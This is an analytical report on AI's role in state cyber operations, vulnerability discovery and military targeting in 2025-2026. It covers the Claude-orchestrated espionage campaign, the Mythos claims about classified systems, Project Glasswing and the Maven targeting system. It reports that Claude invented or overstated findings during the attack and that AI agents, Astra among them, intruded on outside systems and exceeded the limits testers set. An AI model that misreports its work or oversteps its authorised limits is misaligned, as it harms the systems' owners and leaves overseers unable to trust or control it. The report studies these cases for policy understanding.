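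The hackers went after about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work by itself, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary of the case by the law firm Paul Weiss. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps in each operation, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to using them. The hackers got into only a few of the targets.

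Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check its findings, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security researchers doubted the whole account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would have let other organisations look for the same intruders, and the hackers had mostly used ordinary, freely available tools. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Critics also pointed out that Anthropic benefits when people think its products are powerful.

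Later tests show that models can now do unaided what Tentler found implausible, which answers part of this criticism. But the tests cannot confirm what happened in 2025, and outsiders still depend on Anthropic for the main facts. The figure of 80 to 90 percent is Anthropic's estimate of the share of operational work that Claude carried out, and it may leave out much of the preparation and the analysis of stolen files. It does not mean that the hackers needed only a tenth to a fifth as much human labour, which would let the same team attack five to ten times as many targets.

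### What states did in 2026

Evidence from 2026 is patchier, partly because outsiders can see only some operations. Anthropic could watch the Chinese group because the hackers used its service. A state that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with an outside company, and an American agency working with an American company can classify everything it does. Public cases are therefore a poor guide to which country uses AI most.

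The clearest sign that the United States uses AI in cyber attacks is still the group of Anthropic engineers inside the NSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* cites a June *Financial Times* report that about six of them were adapting Mythos to particular operations. The newspaper's sources said the work could extend to breaking into networks run by countries such as China and Iran. No public source shows that it has done so, or how successful it was.

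Chinese organisations have been building their own tools. RUSI notes that 360 Digital Security Group, a large security company, has reported significant progress with its system for finding software flaws. Neither the company's report nor the Chinese military's purchases of DeepSeek's models shows how well such tools work in real operations.

There is even less public evidence about Russia. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that used an AI model to generate commands to run on the computers it infected. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. In 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that hostile states had been behind 200 attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure in the first five months of the year, and named Russia, China and Iran. Computer Weekly's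 *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* does not indicate how many of them involved AI. Horne expects hackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale.

Officials are more definite about the overall trend. On 22 June the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) said AI was already making intrusions more efficient, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). In Britain, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* links the prime minister's concern to a major AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which disabled some of its online services for days.

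Some of the increase in November may reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI. The reports also contain little information about who was responsible, and criminals and spies can use the same models. The reports therefore support the claim that AI has made attacks easier, but not yet that it has given one state an advantage over another.

### The claim about classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that he had heard about Anthropic's Mythos model from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. By Warner's account, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". Warner was arguing that developers should have to submit frontier models for testing before release, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

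*The Economist* printed the remark a few days later. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026) reproduces the passage, which quotes Warner accurately and attributes the information to Rudd. "Our classified systems" could refer to the NSA's own networks or the wider government's, but many headline writers took it to mean the NSA's. About a week after publication, people on social media were claiming that the agency had confirmed a breach.

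The model was taking part in an authorised exercise by a red team, a group that an organisation asks to attack its own systems to find weaknesses. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, said it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He supposed that the result depended on combining Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". Tom's Hardware repeated this supposition as fact. It also dated the test to 11 June, the day of Warner's hearing.

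An unnamed American official made a more important correction, telling the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* points out that this would be worrying on its own. The official's claim is still much smaller than Warner's. Many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit or give an attacker nothing useful, and a tester working for the owner may have access to the source code and the network that a foreign spy lacks.

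The NSA has not published its findings, so nobody outside government can say which version is more accurate. The official's account fits the public evidence well, since Mythos Preview was finding serious flaws in widely used software at the time. Neither version shows that a foreign state with the same model could get into American classified networks, which are mostly separate from the internet.

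A Chinese official reading Warner's statement would also have had reason to worry that, if Mythos could do this to networks the NSA protects, the agency might be able to do it to Chinese ones. The official would have had to weigh a senior senator's words against an anonymous correction, and Mitre warned that such perceptions can matter as much as the technology.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

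In 2026 AI agents also broke into outside systems without anyone asking them to. When OpenAI announced Astra, it had to add that this was not the model involved in exploiting Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models. Gooding reports that independent testers later caught Astra exceeding the limits they had set. A government that found such an agent in its network might trace it to an American company that works with American intelligence, and could easily mistake the accident for espionage or preparation for war.

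## AI in cyber defence, and how long an attacker's lead lasts

An AI model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the program's maintainers. They can search the code before releasing it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox after gaining access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to better ways of steering them and filtering out false alarms.

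AI has done much less to speed up the later steps, in which people check each flaw, approve a fix and install it on every computer. Attackers can exploit a flaw until those steps are finished.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, held in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws (DARPA first announced 70, then corrected the number). The systems found 54 of these (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37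 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent.

The average cost was about $152 per task, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any scoring success as a task, including a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that they patched. That figure is too high for a single system, because seven teams were working on the same flaws, but it is small compared with a programmer's salary.

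Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final afterwards. They found that fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something crashes, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws by itself. The teams' systems found another 22 that fuzzing missed, mostly thanks to language models. But reliability decided the ranking, because the systems that came second and third stopped working partway through. A system that only applied basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three. Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler AI tools for writing patches, and spent two person-weeks reviewing the results by hand because a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong.

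DARPA then paid the finalists to work on important software in use. By March 2026 they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched a much larger effort, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in roughly the first month. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

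Nobody outside the project can see how many of these flaws the partners have fixed in their own products. Anthropic does publish figures for its separate search of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
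| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The May figures for reports and patches come from a mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). Maintainers had patched about 6 percent of the reported flaws by May and 12 percent by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates by November and confirmed 94 percent of them as real, but Anthropic describes this human review as the step that limits the pace. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

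Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher account in the company's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) says he counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic also counts flaws that maintainers repaired without replying to the report. Anthropic's larger count is probably closer to the truth.

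Garrity's criticism of quality is more convincing. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with those of maintainers. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of flaws high or critical, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent of the same flaws. According to VulnCheck, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of Anthropic's 34 published reports about it as not describing vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Each false report takes time that the maintainer could have spent on a real one.

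Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that he credits to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed flaws before attackers found them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells models, so both have a commercial interest in how people read these numbers.

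Companies that control their own code can patch it faster. Business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Other AI developers have begun similar searches. In October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. The model found 2,300 possible bugs, and OpenAI reproduced 1,700 of them for about $1.2 million, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The Chinese company Z.ai says it has identified 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. To deal with these findings, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*.

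### Why installing a fix matters most

The offence-defence balance is the resources needed to attack successfully relative to those needed to prevent the attack. For software, much of what each side needs is time. A computer is exposed from the day an attacker has a working exploit until the day its owner installs the patch.

Suppose attackers and defenders learn of a flaw on the same day. An exploit is ready on day 1, programmers finish a patch on day 5, and every affected computer has it by day 60. The last computers are exposed for

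5 + 55 − 1 = 59 days

where 5 is the time taken to write the patch, 55 the time taken to install it everywhere and 1 the time taken to build the exploit. If AI lets the programmers finish four days sooner, the exposure falls only to 55 days. If the owners install the patch in 10 days instead of 55, it falls to 14.

Attackers gain much more from the same technology. If they had needed 30 days to build the exploit, the exposure would have been 30 days. Cutting that work to one day nearly doubles the exposure, because everybody had been protected while the attackers were still building the exploit.

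In the past, attackers were fairly often slow to exploit vulnerabilities. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI has made this information far more useful to them. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for Firefox. It produced working exploits for eight of them, the first within an hour. The test used part of the browser on its own, so a real attack would have needed more work. But these fixes typically appeared in Mozilla's public code 19 days before they were released to users. Mozilla has since moved from monthly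 to roughly weekly updates.

By October attackers no longer needed a restricted model for this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned unreleased Firefox fixes into working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Open-source developers have traditionally kept a flaw secret until a fix is ready. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now find such flaws from small public clues, and he wants projects to release fixes faster.

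Many organisations would struggle to install patches any faster. Gunnar Hellekson, a Red Hat executive, told TechTarget that America's 500 largest companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical vulnerability. Suppliers can be slow too. Linux developers fixed one serious flaw in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for millions of computers, were still working on their versions of the fix at the end of the month.

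### Old military and industrial systems

Power stations, factories and warships often run software for decades. Updating it may require shutting down a plant or sending an engineer to each site. If the operator can do this only once a year, a new flaw can stay open for nearly a year, however quickly someone writes the patch. If the manufacturer no longer supports the product, there may never be a patch, and the machine stays exposed until the operator replaces or isolates it. The software developer jyn gives the example of a power grid that runs a version of Windows from 2012, which a repaired Linux kernel does nothing to protect.

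Weapons are among the hardest systems to update, because engineers have to show that a software change has not made the weapon unsafe or unreliable. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, described a weapons programme that had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. AI could now reduce the cost of finding such flaws, but that programme was slow to fix flaws that had already been found.

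Isolation from the internet protects many of these systems but makes them harder to update, so an attacker who gets in may find very old, unpatched flaws. AI could eventually help by rewriting old programs in languages that prevent whole classes of error. Operators would still have to test the new programs and find a time to install them.

### Will defenders catch up?

Anthropic expects attackers to benefit at first and defenders later. For now, models find flaws much faster than people repair them, and cheaper models will soon give criminals and hostile states the same ability. Later, developers will run these models on new code before releasing it, leaving fewer flaws for attackers. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders". Mozilla is more confident. Software makers had long aimed only to make attacks on their products very expensive,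 but Mozilla argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders now "have a chance to win, decisively".

This optimism depends on the supply of flaws running low, and some evidence suggests that it can. Anthropic's ledger marks 1,654 entries as duplicates, and in September Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. During the ten days of OpenAI's Linux scan, other people fixed more than 100 bugs of the same type. If separate searches keep turning up the same flaws, there may not be many left, at least of the kind that today's models can find.

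The opposite argument is that attackers will keep their advantage. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* points out that they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect the whole system. Programmers also keep adding new code, and each better model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. OpenAI's scan supports this view, since it found 1,700 reproducible bugs in Linux after Anthropic and others had been searching the same code for months. jyn, writing in September, thought that attackers were improving faster than defenders and that the hard part was installing fixes. Even perfect software would not stop an attacker who steals a password or deceives an employee.

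Governments have mostly warned about the near future. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies said that AI would improve defence "over time" but was already speeding up attacks. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence sooner than industry thought, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026)). That timeline refers to the models' arrival, and the agencies neither predicted how long attackers would stay ahead nor published any data. They told organisations to install patches faster and called unsupported old systems "strategic liabilities". Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reads the statement as an admission that nobody can now restrict these abilities to well-meaning users.

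Both predictions may be right about different systems. Firefox is already an example of how defenders could catch up, because one organisation controls the code and the browser updates itself. If a turbine controller is updated only every few years, attackers are likely to keep the advantage until it is replaced. A state's overall position therefore depends heavily on how much old equipment it has, and a better AI model does not change that quickly.

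### How long a better model stays ahead

According to the lead premise, a rival who arrives later gains much less. The lag of open-weight models is a rough measure of how long a rival must wait, because any government can download them. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers slightly older models, had estimated a gap of four to seven months, and of six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months. These groups used different tests, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the gap is around half a year.

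AISI estimated in February that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of six and a half months means that the leader's models can complete tasks about 2.6 times as long as the follower's can.

The gap is also wider for some skills than for others. The eWeek article *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on a test of handling known vulnerabilities, at 84.5 percent against 83.8. On a timed test of building exploits, it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247. The American lead is therefore mainly in turning flaws into attacks, and a defender who only needs to find flaws may do nearly as well with the free model.

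These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. An American or Chinese agency may be using an unreleased model well ahead of the public ones. Companies can also delay a release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's files for two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such safeguards do little once the files are public, because users can remove them.

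Theft could end a lead much faster. A trained model is a set of files, and a spy who copies them gets the result of years of research without needing to understand it. A 2024 RAND study listed 38 ways someone might steal a model. The thief would still need enough chips to run it, and the original developer would keep improving its own version. But a state with a good hacking model can use it to try to steal a better one, so the same hacking ability that gives one state a lead can also help its rivals catch up.

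### How long an exploit lasts

Exploits also lose value. An attacker who uses one risks revealing it to the victim, who can tell the software's maker. Once the maker releases a patch, the exploit stops working on every computer that installs the patch. Other attackers may copy the exploit in the meantime. The NSA developed one exploit and reportedly used it for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later, hackers whom the American government linked to North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in countries allied with the United States.

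Until recently, a state could keep an unused exploit for a long time. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers. The exploits lasted nearly seven years on average, and in a typical year outsiders discovered only about 6 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile. AI searches for flaws have probably shortened that lifespan a great deal for popular open-source software, though nobody has published a comparable study since. An agency that built up a stock of Linux exploits in early 2026 may have lost many of them by the end of the year because other people fixed the flaws.

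This gives an exploit's owner a reason to use it early, which makes a surprise attack on many systems at once harder to prepare. The attacker would need many exploits to stay secret until the chosen day, and one intrusion that goes wrong could alert defenders to several of them.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

A six-month lead can matter a great deal for espionage. The victim cannot undo the theft of files, and an intruder who has created a hidden account may keep access after the victim repairs the original flaw. Volt Typhoon had access to some American networks for at least five years, far longer than any plausible lead in AI models. A state with a temporary advantage could use it to gain access that lasts well after its rivals have caught up.

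A lead is less useful to a state preparing for a war whose date it doesn't know. If the war comes two years later, the rival will have had time to copy the model, patch many of the flaws and look for intruders. The leading state would have to keep producing new exploits and regaining lost access, which fits Richard Danzig's description of the first mover's advantage as perishable.

The leader can also use the time to improve defences, which is the purpose of Project Glasswing. With a six-month lead, a company that needs 60 days to install its patches could complete three rounds of repairs before its enemies had an equally good model. An operator that updates its equipment every two years would probably complete none. That operator would benefit more from money spent on faster updates and on replacing old machines, which the government can fund without being ahead in AI.

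Defensive work also benefits the rival. When Anthropic helps repair Linux, it protects Chinese servers as well as American ones, and it may report flaws that American spies were using. Z.ai's reports likewise help American companies. Each side could therefore become safer without making the other less safe, as long as the fixes go into shared software and both sides install them. But the same models can also write exploits, and neither government can see how much of the other's work is defensive.

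## AI in choosing targets

Intelligence from broken ciphers and hacked networks is most useful to an armed force when it shows where to strike. AI now helps turn this intelligence, along with drone and satellite images, into lists of targets. The largest test so far is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, in which American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. AI saved the planners a lot of work. There is much less evidence that it determined the pace of the bombing, or that the pace brought the United States closer to winning.

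A targeting system is the software and procedures that turn intelligence into a prioritized list of targets and their locations. People then decide what to strike and send an aircraft or missile to do it. Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. One example is a drone that circles over an area and dives at any radar it detects. Software that shows an officer where the radars are is not an autonomous weapon, though the difference matters less if the officer approves whatever targets the software lists.

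### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon's main targeting system is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Competition with China was another motive. RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026) reports that Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, feared the United States would fall behind in AI. Google worked on the project at first but left in 2018 after its staff protested, and the data company Palantir took over.

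*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, is the fullest public description of the system. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, company documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile radar in the desert. The image reaches Maven along with drone video, intercepted signals, written reports and other data. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in 2024. An image-recognition model detects the radar and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst can then confirm or correct the label.

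Maven then shows the radar on a map with everything else it has about the area, a step known as data fusion. The analyst can see, for example, whether a listening post has picked up transmissions from the same spot. Staff used to do this by hand, moving between separate systems and sometimes carrying printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said staff spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

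Commanders now have to weigh the radar against other targets. They can list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Maven also compares the aircraft and missiles that could hit the radar by distance, fuel and time to strike, and recommends some of them. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a *Guardian* report that the software accounts for weapon stocks, past performance against similar targets and the legal grounds for a strike. An officer approves the strike and orders it from the same screen. Drones or satellites then observe the site again, and Maven can use the damage reports to draw up a new list within minutes.

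Maven could detect objects and combine data before it gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. An image-recognition model can find trucks in a photograph, but it cannot read a report or suggest why the trucks are there. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. An officer might ask which depots have become busier this month. The combined system suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised by The Decoder. It is unclear how much of this Claude did and how much the older software did.

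### Where the figures come from

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that American forces had hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as quoted in Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*. CENTCOM's running totals were slightly lower, at 900 after one day, 1,200 after two and 1,700 after three, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Israel hit more than 750 other targets on the first day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, which puts the American pace after day ten at 300 to 500 targets a day.

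The White House published the total of 13,000 targets on 8 April, after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the same total for the first month. He may have confused targets with combat flights, because CENTCOM's one-month report, covered in Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026), lists 12,300 targets and 13,000 flights.

The claim of a tenfold gain comes from officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. Manson reported it in her book. According to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a summary of her account, image recognition raised the number of targets American forces could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and language models raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026), also relying on Manson, describes these as the numbers of targets the system could process, which is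 more plausible. American forces reported hitting only about 1,000 targets even on their busiest day in Iran, and an officer may reject a target that the system has processed. The starting point of under 100 is also low for a major war, since the American-led coalition hit about 150 targets in the first 24 hours of the 1991 Gulf War.

The claim about analysts comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. In exercises, the corps matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that was widely considered the most efficient in American history. That team had more than 2,000 staff, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, while the corps used about 20. This is the best evidence that Maven saves labour. But it compares exercises with a real war, and computers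 and communications had improved in many other ways over the intervening twenty years, so AI probably explains only part of the saving.

### How much was due to AI

American planners worked from CENTCOM's long-standing target list, CSIS notes, so they did not find 1,000 targets in a day. Officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds in the weeks before the war, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Bases and factories do not move, so planners can prepare strikes on them long in advance.

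After the first day, the pace largely followed the supply of aircraft and munitions. CENTCOM probably held back its scarce long-range missiles, which cost about $3.5 million each. The pace rose between days seven and ten, once Iran's air defences were too weak to stop American aircraft from flying overhead and dropping bombs that cost less than $100,000 each. It then fell again because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest.

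CSIS thinks the planners were also running out of prepared targets. AI should have helped most with this problem, but the pace did not recover. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. Finding targets faster does not increase the number worth bombing. Manson herself said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the 1,000 targets on the first day did not "have to be because of AI".

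Earlier campaigns also suggest that other factors matter more. Most of the figures below come from Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), which took them from military statements. The Iran figures cover only American strikes.

| Campaign | Attacker | Targets hit | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | US-led coalition | 150 | First day | 150 |
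| Islamic State, 2014–15 | US-led coalition | 3,000 | Six months | 17 |
| Gaza, 2023 | Israel | 11,000 | 23 days | 480 |
| Lebanon, 2024 | Israel | 1,600 | First day | 1,600 |
| Yemen, 2025 | United States | 1,000 | 52 days | 19 |
| Iran, 2026 | United States | 1,000 | First day | 1,000 |
| Iran, 2026 | United States | 13,000 | 38 days | 340 |

Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, warns that armed forces variously report targets, strikes or bombs, which are not equivalent. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. Yemen is the most useful comparison because CENTCOM already had Maven, including its language model, and still hit only about 19 targets a day. The size of a campaign evidently depends more on orders, aircraft and the number of available targets than on software.

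Israel's experience is better evidence that AI can raise the pace. According to +972 Magazine, an Israeli publication that Airwars cites, the air force used to run out of worthwhile targets when it struck 100 to 200 a day. A system called Habsora ("the Gospel") then let it find new targets fast enough to keep striking for much longer. But a target list can also grow because the criteria for bombing are looser, so better detection may not explain the whole increase.

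RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that humans alone could not have kept up the pace in Iran. But it cautions that algorithms do separate tasks, such as tracking objects or estimating damage to nearby buildings, rather than turning raw data into a finished, approved target. Some of these tasks are more automated than others. Humans also had years to prepare much of the target list. AI probably helped most by letting a small staff quickly sort the list, match weapons to targets and keep the plan up to date.

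### The school in Minab

Speed is less useful if the targets are wrong. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Newer versions are probably better, but *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran.

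On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. It was the worst known American error of the war, and it did not involve a misread image. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based partly on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

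The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. By 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard when staff loaded it into Maven, and the school became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

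Several people could have caught the mistake. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, which left little time for checking. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to warn them about outdated information, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and CENTCOM's from ten people to one. The teams did not review the site, though it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

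The same outdated record could have misled planners who had no AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. RUSI also attributes the error to people. But Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, so AI probably left people less time to notice the school.

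Better software could also have helped. After the strike, Palantir added a tool that looks for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target, and it has reportedly caught some problems. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces seldom get such features because they seldom ask for them. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. By late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

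An object detector can also correctly detect a vehicle without identifying who is inside. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The survivor says he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

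Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where the military introduced it in December 2017. This does not show that Maven increased the harm, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it.

### Human approval at high tempo

In March Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, and that AI could cut processes from hours or even days to seconds. His critics mostly accept that a person approves each strike, but doubt that the approval means much. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine recommends. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that reviewers have so little time for each target that they will make mistakes.

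At 1,000 targets a day, commanders must approve one every 86 seconds on average. Reviewing each target for half an hour would take 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts, which the Pentagon could easily provide. At 5,000 targets a day, it would take more than 300 people, which would offset much of the reduction in analysts. Careful review is therefore possible at high speed, but only if commanders assign enough people to it. Commanders planning a surprise attack can also do much of the review before the war begins.

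In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call described a system called Lavender, which Israel used in its war in Gaza to score people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It had marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets, a figure repeated in NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. The reporters relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. A 10 percent error rate would put 3,700 people on the list by mistake.

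The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law. Outsiders cannot check either account. In both, a person makes the decision, and the accounts differ mainly over how carefully that person examined the target.

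A late human check probably prevented a confrontation with China in spring 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reports that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the cargo, and it had misidentified the material. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst then used AI to put the answer into the official report format, which readers were used to trusting.

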